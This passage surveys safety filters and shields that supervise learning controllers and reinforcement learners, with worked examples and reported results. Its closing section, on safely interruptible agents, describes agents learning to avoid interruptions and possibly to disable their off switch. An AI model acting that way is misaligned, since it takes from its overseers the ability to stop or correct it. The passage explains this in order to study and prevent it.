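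The value of γ determines how early the corrections begin. With γ = 10, the filter lets the robot accelerate at 3 until it is about 11.6 metres away, which is roughly where the switching supervisor took over. A large γ therefore makes the filter behave much like the switching supervisor.

### What the smoother behaviour costs

With γ = 1, the filter makes the robot brake at 15 metres, where a switch would still let it accelerate. So the filter makes small corrections to many actions that a switch would leave alone. Bajcsy and Fisac show that, given an exact solution to the safety problem, a filter that gives the agent as much freedom as possible is a switch. Designers who choose gradual correction give up some of the agent's freedom for smoother motion. That smoothness isn't automatic, and Xu, Tabuada and colleagues (2016), in *Robustness of Control Barrier Functions for Safety Critical Control*,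 worked out conditions under which the corrected command varies continuously with the state.

The correction takes little computation. In many machines the command enters the equations of motion linearly, so the condition on u is also linear. The optimisation is then a quadratic program, which standard software solves quickly. If there is only one condition and the command has no limits, a formula gives the answer directly.

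Finding a valid h is harder. The distance d doesn't work for the robot because the motor command has no immediate effect on how fast d is shrinking, only on how fast it will shrink a moment later. The filter would have nothing to correct until too late. Ames and colleagues describe one general method that defines h using a fallback. For each state, h is the smallest clearance the system would reach if the fallback took over there. For the braking robot, this gives d − v²/2a again. The fallback then always satisfies the condition, so the filter always has at least one action to choose from. But the filter also needs the rate at which h changes with each part of the state, and estimating this by simulation takes a lot of computation for machines with many variables.

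The guarantee also depends on the model. In the example above, the robot never braked harder than 3.8, so the worn tyres from the previous section, which could manage only 4, would still have stopped it. If the filter had been switched on at 11 metres instead, the robot would have needed to brake at 4.5 immediately, and it would have hit the obstacle. Ames and colleagues point out that the condition tolerates some error, because if noise pushes the system out of the set, h is negative and the condition requires h to rise. This helps only if the machine has enough control left to raise h, which a robot that needs its full braking just to keep h constant does not.

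### Keeping a plan for the way back

A predictive safety filter avoids the search for h by planning while the machine runs. At each step, the filter in Wabersich and Zeilinger's *Safe exploration of nonlinear dynamical systems* (2018) looks for a sequence of commands that obeys every limit and ends in a small set of states already known to be safe. It picks the sequence whose first command is nearest to the agent's proposal and applies that command. If it can't find a new sequence, it follows the rest of the last one, as Black-Box Simplex does. But this filter can adjust the proposed command, whereas Black-Box Simplex can only accept or reject it.

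Because the model is imperfect, the filter tightens the limits for later steps of the plan, where errors have had longer to build up. It also keeps plans out of regions where the model is too uncertain. Wabersich and Zeilinger prove that if the remaining model error is small enough, the system stays safe for all time with a chosen probability.

Wabersich and Zeilinger tested the filter on a simulated pendulum that had to learn to swing upright, to 180 degrees, without passing 185. The learner succeeded after eight attempts, or about 30 seconds of motion, and never broke the limit, whereas the same learner broke it when run without the filter. The filter also intervened less as the model improved. The test is evidence that the method can work, but the full proof doesn't cover it because they used simulations to choose how much to tighten the limits.

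In a later paper, *Predictive control barrier functions* (2021), they warn that even minor departures from the model can make the filter fail, because the machine may end up in a state from which the planner can't find a way back to safety. They add a second planning problem that penalizes violations of the safety limits instead of forbidding them, so it always has a solution. Following its plans brings the machine back towards the states where the original filter works.

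### Why the smallest correction now can cost more later

A filter that minimises each correction separately does not account for the larger corrections that may be needed later. Suppose a robot travelling at 10 metres per second has to move 1.5 metres sideways to miss a post. If it starts 20 metres away, it has two seconds and needs a sideways acceleration of 0.75 metres per second squared. If it starts 10 metres away, it has one second and needs 3 metres per second squared. Measured as squared acceleration added up over time, the late swerve takes eight times the effort. The filter will still tend to wait, because no correction is required yet at 20 metres.

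*Non-Myopic Safety Filtering with Learned Intervention Cost-to-Go* (Autenrieb, Spiller and colleagues, November 2026) describes a filter that uses a neural network trained to estimate how much correction each state will eventually require. The filter penalises actions that raise this estimate too much, even if they are safe for now. The barrier condition stays in force whatever the network predicts, so a bad prediction can waste effort but can't make the filter accept an action that breaks the condition.

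They tested it on a simulated drone that had to fly past two spherical obstacles, from 100 starting points that they had not used in training. Effort here is the squared difference between the proposed and applied commands, added up over 90 steps:

| Filter | Mean effort | Mean computing time per step (ms) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary barrier filter | 200.5 | 0.31 |
| Barrier filter with learned future cost | 101.3 | 3.31 |
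| Filter that plans 15 steps ahead | 83.8 | 24.97 |

The learned estimate cut effort by 49.5%, and the new filter did better than the ordinary one from every starting point. Two more networks, trained separately, cut effort by 50.6% and 49.2%. In one run, the first proposed command was safe, so the ordinary filter did not change it, although the network predicted that this would add 2.04 to the future effort. The new filter used 0.72 on an early correction, but 57% less effort than the ordinary filter over the whole run. It also kept the drone at least 0.217 metres from the obstacles, compared with 0.062 metres under the ordinary filter.

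The obstacles were in the same places in training and testing, and Autenrieb and colleagues leave other environments and errors in the model to future work. They state that their mathematical bound doesn't guarantee an improvement over the ordinary filter. The network learned the cost of correcting one fixed controller, so its estimates may go out of date when a learning update changes what an adaptive agent proposes. The barrier would still protect the drone, but the reduction in correction cost could disappear.

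The early correction also shows that intervention can be measured by the number of commands altered or by the total amount of correction. It altered a command that the ordinary filter would have left unchanged, which looks like over-intervention by the first measure, but it reduced the total correction. Hobbs and colleagues allow for either view when they define a supervisor's aim as staying close to the desired command. They write that closeness is commonly measured by the size of the difference at each moment, but can also be measured by the difference accumulated over time.

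### A bound on needless intervention

In *Sampling-Based Safety Filter with Probabilistic Restrictiveness Guarantee* (April 2026), Park, Sung and Ahn try to limit over-intervention directly. Their filter calculates where the proposed action would take the machine, then generates hundreds of random plans from there. If at least one plan is safe, the filter allows the action and stores the safest plan. If none is safe, it follows its stored plan instead.

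The random search may miss a safe plan. With 757 plans, Park and colleagues can show that when the filter overrides the agent, the chance that one more random plan would have been safe is almost certainly no more than 10%. If more than a tenth of the plans were safe, the chance of drawing 757 unsafe ones in a row would be below 0.9⁷⁵⁷, or less than one in 10³⁴.

More than 10% of overrides could still be needless, because the bound concerns the plans that the search tends to generate, and a safe plan may be of a kind that it almost never tries. If the search only tried accelerating towards a wall, the supervisor would override the agent every time and still satisfy the bound. Park and colleagues acknowledge that the bound depends on how the plans are generated and can't serve as an absolute measure.

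They compared two methods of generating plans on the same grid of robot positions, with 757 plans for each method. The first led to overrides at 4,672 positions and the second at 5,730, and both satisfied the bound. At least 1,058 of the second method's overrides were needless, because the first method had found a safe plan from those positions.

They also tested the filter at a simulated road junction, where a learned policy controlled the vehicles. With five vehicles, the policy alone caused a collision in 15 of 100 cases. The filter prevented all 15 collisions, but it intervened in 38 cases, at least 23 of which would not have ended in a collision without it.

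### Blending the agent with the fallback

Another way to avoid abrupt switching is to mix the two commands. Cao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Online Learning via Smooth Safety-Structured Policy Composition*, a group that includes Lui Sha, presented a system of this kind in June, called AutoSafe. The action it applies is

(1 − λ) × the agent's action + λ × the fallback's action,

where the weight λ rises from 0 when the machine is well inside the safe set to 1 at the edge. A parameter p, which the system learns along with the policy, sets how suddenly it rises. Halfway to the edge, the fallback has a weight of about 38% if p is 1, but only 8% if p is 5.

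Blending the agent's action with the fallback's can produce an unsafe action even when one of the two is safe. If the agent swerves left around a post and the fallback swerves right, the average hits the post. AutoSafe therefore still depends on a hard rule that gives the fallback full control when the monitor detects that the safety margin has run out. An earlier blending method without such a rule averaged more than 47,000 safety violations on a simulated drone, while AutoSafe had none on that task or the three other simulated tasks.

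Simplex did as well as AutoSafe on the two simpler tasks, balancing a pole and regulating blood glucose, and earned a slightly higher reward on the second. On the drone it averaged 50 violations, and its policy learned very little. (A later section explains how overrides disrupt learning.) The barrier filter averaged 877 violations on the drone and about 17,500 on a four-legged robot. It should have had none with a valid barrier and an exact model, so these results are better evidence that those conditions are hard to meet than that the theory is wrong. AutoSafe also depends on a model of the machine, which engineers need to design its fallback and monitor. Cao and colleagues note that an inaccurate or overcautious model can limit what the agent learns.

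### When the filter is nearly always active

Small corrections can add up to a large loss of control. In *Barrier Functions Against Safety Drift in Shared Control*, Uzun and Yildiz (2026) simulated an F-16 whose pitch depends on the sum of two commands, one from a model of a human pilot and one from an automatic assistant. The filter acts only on the assistant. It uses the unassisted pilot's behaviour as the reference, keeping the flight and the pilot's workload close to what they would have been without the assistant.

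Uzun and Yildiz gave the assistant four different faults, and counted the filter as active whenever the assistant's command differed at all from what it had proposed:

| Assistant | Filter active (% of time) | Tracking error without filter, relative to pilot alone | Tracking error with filter, relative to pilot alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy | 57.7 | −30.2% | −12.9% |
| Drifting | 100 | +13.8% | +0.9% |
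| Frozen | 100 | +7.5% | −0.5% |
| Reversed | 67.1 | +61.9% | +11.1% |
| Amplified 35 times | 97.2 | +76.7% | −13.3% |

It would be odd to call the assistant in charge when the filter alters its command 100% of the time. With the drifting and frozen faults, the filter pushed the command towards zero, and the aircraft flew almost as if the pilot were alone. But the share of time the filter is active doesn't show how much the assistant contributes. With the amplified assistant, the filter was active 97.2% of the time, yet the aircraft tracked its target better than with the pilot alone, so the assistant was still helping.

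A better test is whether a different proposal from the agent would have changed the action. When the braking robot is 15 metres from the obstacle, the filter applies −2.5 whether the agent proposes 0 or 3, so the agent has no influence over the robot's speed. If the robot can also steer, the agent may still be choosing its direction. Under AutoSafe with a fallback weight of 38%, 62% of any change in the agent's proposal still carries through to the action. An agent can therefore remain largely in control while being corrected constantly, though it can also lose control completely for the few seconds that matter most.

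How often the filter is active is also a poor sign of whether anything is wrong. It was active 57.7% of the time with a healthy assistant and 67.1% with one that pushed in exactly the wrong direction. An engineer with only these figures would have little reason to suspect that the filter had removed more than half of the healthy assistant's benefit, or that the other assistant was working against the pilot.

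## Restricting a reinforcement learner to safe actions

A reinforcement learner improves its policy by trying actions and observing the rewards. Early in training it doesn't know which actions are dangerous, and it can't learn from a penalty for accidents until it has had some. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) therefore proposes a *shield*, a supervisor that engineers compute before training and that limits the learner to permitted actions from its first step. Unlike the filters in the previous section, which mostly adjust continuous commands such as an acceleration, a shield usually deals with a short list of separate actions, such as "north" or "stop", where it makes little sense to look for the nearest safe one.

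### From a safety rule to permitted actions

Engineers need a safety rule and a model of the environment to build a shield. They write the rule in *temporal logic*, a notation for statements about what happens over time. For example, G means "at every step", so G(level < 100) means that a tank's level never reaches 100 litres.

Alshiekh and colleagues use the example of a hot-water tank that must never overflow or run dry. To limit wear, its valve must also stay in each new position for at least three seconds. A supervisor can't enforce the three-second rule from the water level alone, because it also needs the time when the valve last moved. Software therefore converts the rule into a *safety automaton*, a small state machine that records whatever part of the past the rule depends on. The method covers rules that forbid something bad, such as an overflow, but not rules that require something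 good to happen eventually, such as a delivery.

The model is an *abstraction*, which lists what could happen next and leaves out anything irrelevant to safety. For the tank, it only has to include an inflow of 1 to 2 litres per second when the valve is open, and an outflow of 0 to 1. These limits are enough to work out the shield by hand. Once opened, the valve must stay open for three seconds, and the level could rise by 6 litres in that time, so the shield forbids opening it at 94 litres or more. Closing it could lower the level by 3 litres, so the shield forbids closing it at 3 litres or less. The learner's task is to save heating energy, but the shield can be built without modelling how energy use depends on the level.

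For larger problems, software combines the automaton and the abstraction into a game. The agent plays against an opponent who controls everything the agent doesn't. Suppose a delivery robot has to cross this stretch of pavement, with a canal running just below row 1:

| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row 3 | start | dry | dry | goal |
| Row 2 | dry | ice | ice | dry |
| Row 1 | dry | dry | ice | dry |

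The robot can go north, south, east or west, or stop. On a dry square it moves as commanded. On ice it may slide one square south regardless of the command. The opponent decides when it slides. The robot loses if it ever enters the canal.

The software works backwards from the canal. At C1 the opponent can push the robot straight into the water, so C1 is lost. At C2 the opponent can push it into C1, so C2 is lost too. B2 is also icy, but a slide from there ends on B1, which is dry. Another pass finds no more lost squares, so the calculation stops. The ten remaining squares are the *winning region*, the states from which the agent can avoid ever losing, however the opponent plays.

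The shield permits an action only if it can't take the robot out of this region. At C3, for example, the robot may go east, go west or stop, but not go south. At B2 it may do anything except go east. The robot can still reach the goal along row 3.

The winning region is the viability kernel of the abstract model, the largest set of states that any controller could keep safe. Engineers therefore don't have to design a fallback and then work out which states it can recover from. Every state in the region has at least one permitted action, and any sequence of permitted actions is safe. This holds no matter how slowly the learner improves, provided the abstraction includes everything the real environment can do. The computation needed to build the shield depends on the safety rule and the abstraction, so details such as the robot's parcels and delivery times don't add to it.

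### Offering a list or correcting a choice

Alshiekh and colleagues describe two places to put the shield. It can come before the learner and give it a list of permitted actions, or it can come after the learner and replace a chosen action that isn't permitted. At C3, the first kind of shield lists east, west and stop. The second kind intervenes only if the learner chooses south.

*Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (Pranger and Könighofer, 2026) calls these pre-shields and post-shields. A pre-shield requires a learning algorithm that can accept a list of permitted actions. A post-shield works with any algorithm, but its corrections can bias what the agent learns, which the next section discusses. Engineers also have to choose the replacement action, which can be a fixed one such as braking, the safest one available, or the permitted action that the learner rates highest. The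 last option disrupts the learned policy least.

### When no action is perfectly safe

Suppose the ice spreads to C3. The backward calculation now removes C3 as well, so column C blocks every route and the shield keeps the robot from its goal for ever. Yet the crossing may be very safe. If the robot slides on only 1% of its moves on ice, and keeps heading east, it reaches the canal only by sliding three times in a row, which is a one-in-a-million chance. Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026), in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs*, point out that classical shields block any action that could lead to disaster, however small the probability. (An MDP, or Markov decision process, is a model that gives the probability of each next state after each action.)

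A *probabilistic shield* allows some risk. Pranger and Könighofer define the risk of an action as the probability of eventually breaking the safety rule if the agent takes that action and then acts as safely as possible. With an *absolute threshold* of 0.01, the shield permits every action whose risk is at most 1%. When no action in a state qualifies, their shield permits only the least risky ones.

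A *relative threshold* compares each action with the safest one available. If the safest action survives with probability 0.99 and the relative threshold is 0.95, the shield allows actions with a survival probability of at least 0.95 × 0.99 = 0.9405. In a worse state, where the safest action survives with probability 0.9, the minimum falls to 0.855, whereas an absolute threshold of 0.95 would rule out every action. A relative threshold always leaves the learner at least one allowed action, but it allows more risk in the states that are already the most dangerous.

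The amount of risk a shield allows also depends on whether the ratio applies to survival or to risk. Heck and colleagues describe a version that uses risk. In the first example, the lowest risk is 0.01, so their version allows risks up to 0.01/0.95, or about 0.0105, which means a survival probability of about 0.9895. If a completely safe action exists, the lowest risk is zero, so this shield allows no risk, just like a classical one.

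### Small risks add up over a run

Neither threshold limits the risk of a whole run. At each step, the shield calculates risk as if the agent will act as safely as possible after that step, and leaves out the risk the agent has already taken. If the agent survives each step with probability 0.999, it survives a run of 1,000 steps with probability 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.37.

One remedy is to limit the risk of the whole run. Heck and colleagues proved that with a limit of zero, a shield can make every policy safe without interfering with policies that were already safe. They also proved that for any limit strictly between zero and one, there are environments in which no shield can do both.

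Their proof uses a model with five states, and the argument also works for a delivery robot. Suppose a depot sends the robot down North Street or South Street with equal probability. Each street has a shortcut with a 2% chance of an accident, and the limit for the whole run is 1%. A policy that takes the shortcut on only one of the streets has a total risk of 1%, which is acceptable, but a policy that takes it on both has a risk of 2%. When the robot is on North Street and proposes the shortcut, the shield has no information about what the robot's policy would have done on South Street. Blocking the shortcut may interfere with a safe policy, but allowing it on both streets lets an unsafe policy through.

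An *optimistic* shield assumes that the agent would have acted as safely as possible on any path it didn't take. It never interferes with a safe policy, but it can let an unsafe one through. A *pessimistic* shield assumes the worst about those paths, so it is always safe, but in Heck and colleagues' tests it was about as restrictive as a classical shield.

They also describe a compromise: deciding in advance where the agent may take risks. A shield could allow the North Street shortcut and forbid the South Street one. This shield would be safe, but allowing any more policies would make it unsafe. To build such shields gradually, they begin with a classical shield and record the actions the agent proposes. After each run, they permit more of these actions, as long as the worst policy the shield would then allow stays within the limit. They must wait until the run is over because a shield that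 changed during a run might allow each shortcut when the robot was on that street, which would bring back the 2% risk.

They tested this on four simulated tasks. In the results below, the agent pursued reward without regard to safety, and the risk limit was 20% per run. The per-step shield lets each action add a fixed amount of risk.

| Task | Risk with no shield | Actions allowed by classical shield | Per-step shield: risk, actions allowed | Gradually built shield: risk, actions allowed |
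|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slippery corridor | 12.5% | 2.0% | 12.5%, 73.5% | 12.5%, 93.6% |
| Power management | 47.9% | 77.1% | 47.9%, 100% | 6.2%, 87.0% |
| Drone delivery, small map | 24.0% | 20.7% | 24.0%, 100% | 16.0%, 53.8% |
| Drone delivery, large map | 91.2% | 16.0% | 13.9%, 91.5% | 19.7%, 73.3% |

The classical shield reduced the risk to zero in every task. In the corridor, though, the agent was already within the limit, so blocking 98% of its actions was over-intervention by the standard the engineers had set. The per-step shield exceeded the limit in two tasks because it allowed every action. In the power-management task it did so even when the limit was 1%. But it gave the best result on the large drone map, where it was safer and less restrictive than the new shield. However, engineers can't know beforehand whether the per-step shield will keep to the limit.

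Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, give the learner a risk budget. At each step, the learner chooses an action and assigns a new risk budget to each state that could follow. The average of these new budgets, weighted by how likely each state is, can't exceed the current one. For example, before the depot picks a street, the robot could assign 2% to North Street and 0% to South Street, which averages 1%. Every policy the shield allows then stays within the risk limit. Under some further conditions, the learner can earn almost as much reward as the best safe policy would. This doesn't contradict the impossibility proof, because that proof concerns shields that rely only on what the agent has done so far, whereas here the learner also has to set its budgets before it knows which street it will get.

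### When nobody knows the probabilities

All these calculations use the probabilities in the model, which engineers often have to estimate from data. If a robot crosses an icy square 100 times without sliding, the simplest estimate of the risk is zero, and a shield that relies on that estimate will treat the square as safe. But the standard 95% confidence interval for the risk extends to about 3.6%, and to about 0.4% even after 1,000 crossings without a slide.

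A *robust shield* assumes the worst probabilities consistent with the data. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues compared robust shields with shields built from simple estimates, in two versions each of a media-streaming task, a grid with bombs, and the game Pacman. They collected between 10 and 20,000 samples for each action in each state. With small and moderate samples, the shields based on simple estimates often failed to meet the safety requirement, although agents using them frequently earned high rewards. Agents using robust shields met the requirement but earned less, and their results approached those obtained with a perfect model as the samples grew. In a slippery version of Pacman, the smallest samples left so much uncertainty that no robust shield could meet the requirement. The researchers used only three training runs per setting, but their theory predicts the same pattern.

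They also had a simulator from which they could sample every action in every state, including dangerous ones. A robot learning on a real street has to collect its data while it works. Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, studied shields that improve as the agent explores. Their shield has information about which states can follow each action but not how likely they are. It estimates those probabilities and updates the estimates every 1,000 training episodes.

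A robust shield can't distinguish actions known to be risky from actions nobody has tried. It blocks both, so the agent never collects the data that would show which untried actions are harmless. Using an *optimistic* estimate, which assumes the best probabilities consistent with the data, avoids this but allows more risk. If an action's estimated risk is between 10% and 30% and the limit is 20%, a robust shield blocks it and an optimistic one allows it.

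Brorholt and colleagues chose a robust shield as their default but let the agent ignore it on 5% of steps, when it picked at random from all actions, including blocked ones. When they restricted these random choices to permitted actions, the agent tended to stop exploring once it had found one acceptable route, and in two of the five environments it missed better ones. Because of these unshielded steps, the shield can't guarantee safety during training. Even so, in most of the environments the agent had about as many accidents as one whose shield used the true probabilities.

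The shield also has to look far enough ahead. In one environment, the agent collects rewards near a gravity well that can drag it in. In another, it chooses between two roads that are each 100 steps long, one of them safe and the other better paid but risky. These are averages over 100 repetitions:

| Steps the shield looks ahead | Gravity well: reward | Gravity well: unsafe episodes | Two roads: reward | Two roads: unsafe episodes |
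|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 24.61 | 47.1% | 9.57 | 40.1% |
| 50 | 19.36 | 13.2% | 9.57 | 40.1% |
| 100 | 8.27 | 4.0% | 5.12 | 0.0% |
| 200 | 1.24 | 1.5% | 5.12 | 0.0% |

At the gravity well, an agent with no shield earned a reward of 30.35 but was unsafe in 99.2% of episodes. With a shield that used the true probabilities, the agent earned 19.86 and was unsafe in 4.5% of episodes. With the adaptive shield and a 100-step lookahead, it was about as safe but earned less than half as much, mostly because the adaptive shield did not have the true probabilities.

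A robust shield can make the agent less safe. In a simulated aircraft-avoidance task, the agent first found an imperfect route. Because it flew this route often, the estimates for it became precise, while those for other routes remained uncertain and therefore looked worse. The shield kept the agent on the imperfect route, although a safer one may have existed. The shield was meant to allow only actions with a risk of 5% or less, but it usually found none and allowed the least risky ones instead. The final policy was unsafe in about 8% of episodes.

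Repeated updates also create a statistical problem. *Data-Driven Synthesis of Probabilistic Controlled Invariant Sets for Linear MDPs* (Hashimoto, Kimura and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to build a shield from data and enlarge it as more data arrives. The method's confidence guarantee applies to a set of states chosen in advance. If engineers use the same data to search for a set and to certify it, and repeat this at every update, the guarantee no longer follows without a further argument.

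### What shields do to training

Shielding can make learning faster as well as safer, because the agent spends less time on attempts that end in disaster. Pranger and Könighofer tested this in MiniGrid, a popular collection of small grid worlds, to which they added slippery tiles and moving opponents. They trained each agent five times. In one world, the agent had to reach a goal without slipping into lava, and each slippery tile had a 10% chance of pushing it sideways. They compared shields with thresholds of 0.01 and 0.001 against unshielded training. Both shielded agents earned high rewards early and had few accidents. The unshielded agent also learned to earn reasonable rewards, but kept falling into the lava throughout training.

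The difference was larger in a world with an opponent that patrolled the grid. Pranger and Könighofer used a threshold of zero and computed the shield as if the opponent would always make the worst possible move for the agent. The shielded agent soon learned to reach the goal. The unshielded agent never learned to avoid the opponent, and its reward stayed low. The strict shield helped because it left a safe route open and the agent did not have to discover how to avoid capture.

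These conditions were favourable because the software generated the shield's model directly from the grid world, so the two matched exactly. The tool also has to list every state of the model individually, which limits it to small problems.

Strict shields did much worse when the model was uncertain. In another of Brorholt and colleagues' environments, an ant must get past a predator to reach a goal. With a shield built from simple estimates, the ant almost never left the area around its starting point. The update interval also had large effects. With the robust shield, updating every 250 episodes instead of every 1,000 reduced the ant's average reward from 5.27 to −10.74. In an environment with sinkholes, the same change raised the average reward from 57.05 to 78.71. The researchers found no update interval that was best in every environment.

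*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding* (Ascari, Tamassia and colleagues, 2026) presents a shield designed to look further ahead without a model of the environment. The agent chooses among *options*, which are sequences of actions such as "drive north to the next junction". A neural network learns to estimate the probability that a whole option will finish safely, and the shield makes dangerous options less likely without forbidding them. Suppose the agent would go north 80% of the time and west 20%, and the estimated chance of finishing safely is 10% for north and 90% for west. The shield multiplies the probability of choosing each option by its estimated chance of finishing safely, then rescales the results to total 100%. The agent now goes north about 31% of the time and west about 69%.

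The experiments used a simulated city where pedestrians block the shortest route during school hours, with ten training runs per method. On a small map, the car had a 30% chance at each step of repeating its previous action instead of taking the new one, so it had to plan its turns and stops early. Option shielding led to 75% fewer violations than a shield that looked one step ahead. When the network had trained on earlier data, the reduction was 98%. Both shields let the car reach the goal.

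On a larger map, the agent with the one-step shield had few violations but never learned to reach the goal. The unshielded agent that chose single actions also failed, so this result doesn't show that the shield was too strict. Only the agents that chose whole options learned the long detour around the school. Among these, option shielding reduced violations by 87% compared with no shield, and by 83% compared with a common method that adjusts a penalty for violations during training. With a pretrained network, violations were close to zero. The results without pretraining are the better guide for a robot that has to learn on real streets, because the pretraining data would have to come from driving near pedestrians or from a good simulator.

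## After an override: what the agent learns and when it regains control

At each step, a reinforcement learner records the state, the action, the reward and the state that followed. When the supervisor overrides the agent, the recorded action can be either the one the agent proposed or the one the machine carried out, and the choice affects what the agent learns.

### Which action goes in the record

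*Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes the usual options for what the learner records after an override: the executed action, the proposed action, the proposed action with a penalty, or both the executed action and the penalised proposal as separate records.

A small example shows how much this matters. *Q-learning*, a standard learning method, keeps a value Q for each action in each state, which estimates the total reward that will follow. After each step, it moves the value part of the way towards what it has just observed:

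Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α[r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)].

Here r is the reward, α is the learning rate, and γ now stands for the weight given to future rewards. The maximum is over the actions a′ available in the next state, s′.

Suppose a delivery robot reaches a blind corner, where it can cut the corner or brake. It has learned on open roads that speed pays, so it values cutting at 8 and braking at 2. It proposes to cut, the supervisor brakes instead, and the robot gets round slowly for a reward of 4. If the trip ends there, α is 0.5 and the penalty is 3, the values change as follows:

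| What the learner records | After one override: cut | After one override: brake | Long run: cut | Long run: brake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executed action | 8 | 3 | 8 | 4 |
| Proposed action, no penalty | 6 | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| Proposed action, with penalty | 4.5 | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| Both | 4.5 | 3 | 1 | 4 |

The long-run figures are for a robot that occasionally tries each action at random. If it records only executed actions, it learns the value of braking but nothing about cutting, so it never stops proposing to cut. If it records its proposals without a penalty, the two actions end up with equal values, because they have the same result under supervision. With the penalty, it stops proposing to cut after three overrides, or after two if it records both the proposed and executed actions. The robot never crashes in any of these cases, so the penalty is its only sign of danger.

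The algorithm limits which actions an agent can learn from. *On-policy* algorithms learn only from actions that their current policy chose, while *off-policy* ones can also learn from actions chosen some other way. *Safety Filtering While Training* (Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig, 2024) therefore requires on-policy learners to record the action they proposed, but lets off-policy learners treat the supervisor as an expert and record its action. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, advises training the critic, the part of a learner that estimates values, on the executed action and not only on the unsafe proposal.

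Phan, Grosu and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Simplex Architecture*, compared two of the options on a simulated pendulum that a controller had to keep upright. They trained each controller for a million steps and tested it from 1,000 starting points. Controllers trained on the fallback's actions proposed an unrecoverable action in every test, after about 15 steps on average, while those trained on penalised proposals never did so in 500 steps. Both learning algorithms they tried gave this result. However, the runs with penalised proposals ended at the first override while the others continued, so the choice of training data may not explain the whole difference.

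Overrides can also disrupt learning. Cao and colleagues point out that when a fallback replaces many unsafe proposals with the same action, they all lead to the same outcome, so the critic has trouble distinguishing them. In one of their experiments, the task was to hold a cart at the centre of its track or 0.1 or 0.2 metres to one side, but the fallback always drove it back to the centre. With the off-centre targets, overrides became less frequent at first but levelled off after about 20,000 steps, as the critic's errors rose sharply. When the system blended the agent's action with the fallback's instead, the fallback's share kept falling.

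A penalty that grows with the size of the correction restores some of the missing information. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues got their best results by penalising the squared difference between the proposed and executed commands. If a filter reduces an acceleration of 3 to 1, the penalty is 4 times a chosen weight, but if it replaces 3 with −5, the penalty is 64 times that weight. On a small real drone, a controller trained without the filter followed its path badly once the filter was switched on, while one trained with the filter and this penalty flew more smoothly and accurately.

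### Agents that need their supervisor

An agent that trains under a supervisor may never learn to be safe alone. Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues (2022), in *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance*, trained 880 agents and tested them with the supervisor on and off. The tasks were balancing a pendulum and docking a spacecraft in two or three dimensions. These are the success rates for one on-policy algorithm, averaged over ten agents per row:

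| Task | Penalty for overrides in training | Success with supervisor | Success without supervisor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | No | 100% | 100% |
| Pendulum | Yes | 100% | 100% |
| 2D docking | No | 92% | 34% |
| 2D docking | Yes | 73% | 46% |
| 3D docking | No | 50% | 44% |
| 3D docking | Yes | 89% | 92% |

Some agents came to depend on the supervisor while others trained in the same way did not, apparently because of the random numbers used in training. A penalty made dependence less likely but didn't prevent it. In the docking tasks the penalty was only 0.001 per step, and Hamilton and colleagues left the effect of a larger one to future work.

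The agents that did best alone had usually trained without a supervisor but with a penalty for each safety violation. That is fine in a simulator, but on a real street the robot would have to commit real violations to learn from the penalties. Among the supervisors, simplex designs that checked a precomputed safe set worked best for training. Hamilton and colleagues suggest this is because they step in only at the last moment, so the agent gets more varied experience than it would under a filter that keeps nudging it away from the boundary.

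In more recent tests, Jäger and colleagues (2025) ran their path-following policy with and without its supervisor, and *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (2025) did the same for robot policies learned by imitation. The filter left a strong policy largely alone and made a weak one safer. Because these policies hadn't learned under the supervisor, the comparisons show what it contributes but not whether training with it creates dependence.

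An agent's dependence on its supervisor is harmless if the supervisor is always present. *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) uses the same filter in training and deployment so that the policy learns to avoid unnecessary overrides. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) proves that a policy trained this way can eventually perform as well as one trained to account for the safety constraints.

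A policy learned under a supervisor may be suited to that supervisor. When Brorholt and colleagues first updated their shield, after 1,000 training episodes, the agent's reward dropped and recovered only as the policy adapted. Engineers who replace a supervisor should therefore test the agent again, even if they haven't changed the agent.

### Avoiding the override instead of the hazard

An agent can also learn the wrong lesson from penalties. If a supervisor brakes for every drifting carrier bag, a robot that loses reward for each override may learn to avoid windy streets, even though the bags are harmless.

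Overrides can have this effect even without a penalty. Orseau and Armstrong (2016), in *Safely Interruptible Agents*, describe a warehouse robot that earns a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying a box in from outside. When it rains, which is half the time, a person has to shut the robot down outside and carry it in. A trip outside therefore earns 0.5 on average, so the robot learns to stay indoors, although its owners wanted it to fetch boxes. In a more serious case, an agent might learn to disable its off switch. Deleting the interrupted runs from the record is not an easy solution, because it is also likely to bias what the agent learns.

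Orseau and Armstrong call a learner *safely interruptible* if interruptions don't affect what it eventually learns to do. Its own policy should approach the one that would be best if nobody ever interrupted it again. They proved that Q-learning has this property but that a similar method, Sarsa, does not. The difference lies in how each method estimates future reward:

- Q-learning uses r + γ max Q(s′, a′), the value of the best next action.
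- Sarsa uses r + γ Q(s′, a′), where a′ is the next action the agent actually takes.

If the supervisor chooses that next action, Sarsa includes the interruption in its estimate, while Q-learning computes its estimate as if the agent will be free to act. Suppose an agent can stay put and earn 0.9 a step, or venture out and earn 1 a step. Outside, an interruption forces it to take an action that earns nothing. With γ = 0.5, staying put is worth 0.9 + 0.45 + 0.225 + … = 1.8, and venturing out without interruptions is worth 2. If the supervisor interrupts at least half the time, venturing out is worth at most 1.75, so Sarsa learns to stay put, while Q-learning still learns to go out. A small change to Sarsa's update makes it safely interruptible, which is to use an action drawn from the agent's own policy instead of the one the supervisor imposed.

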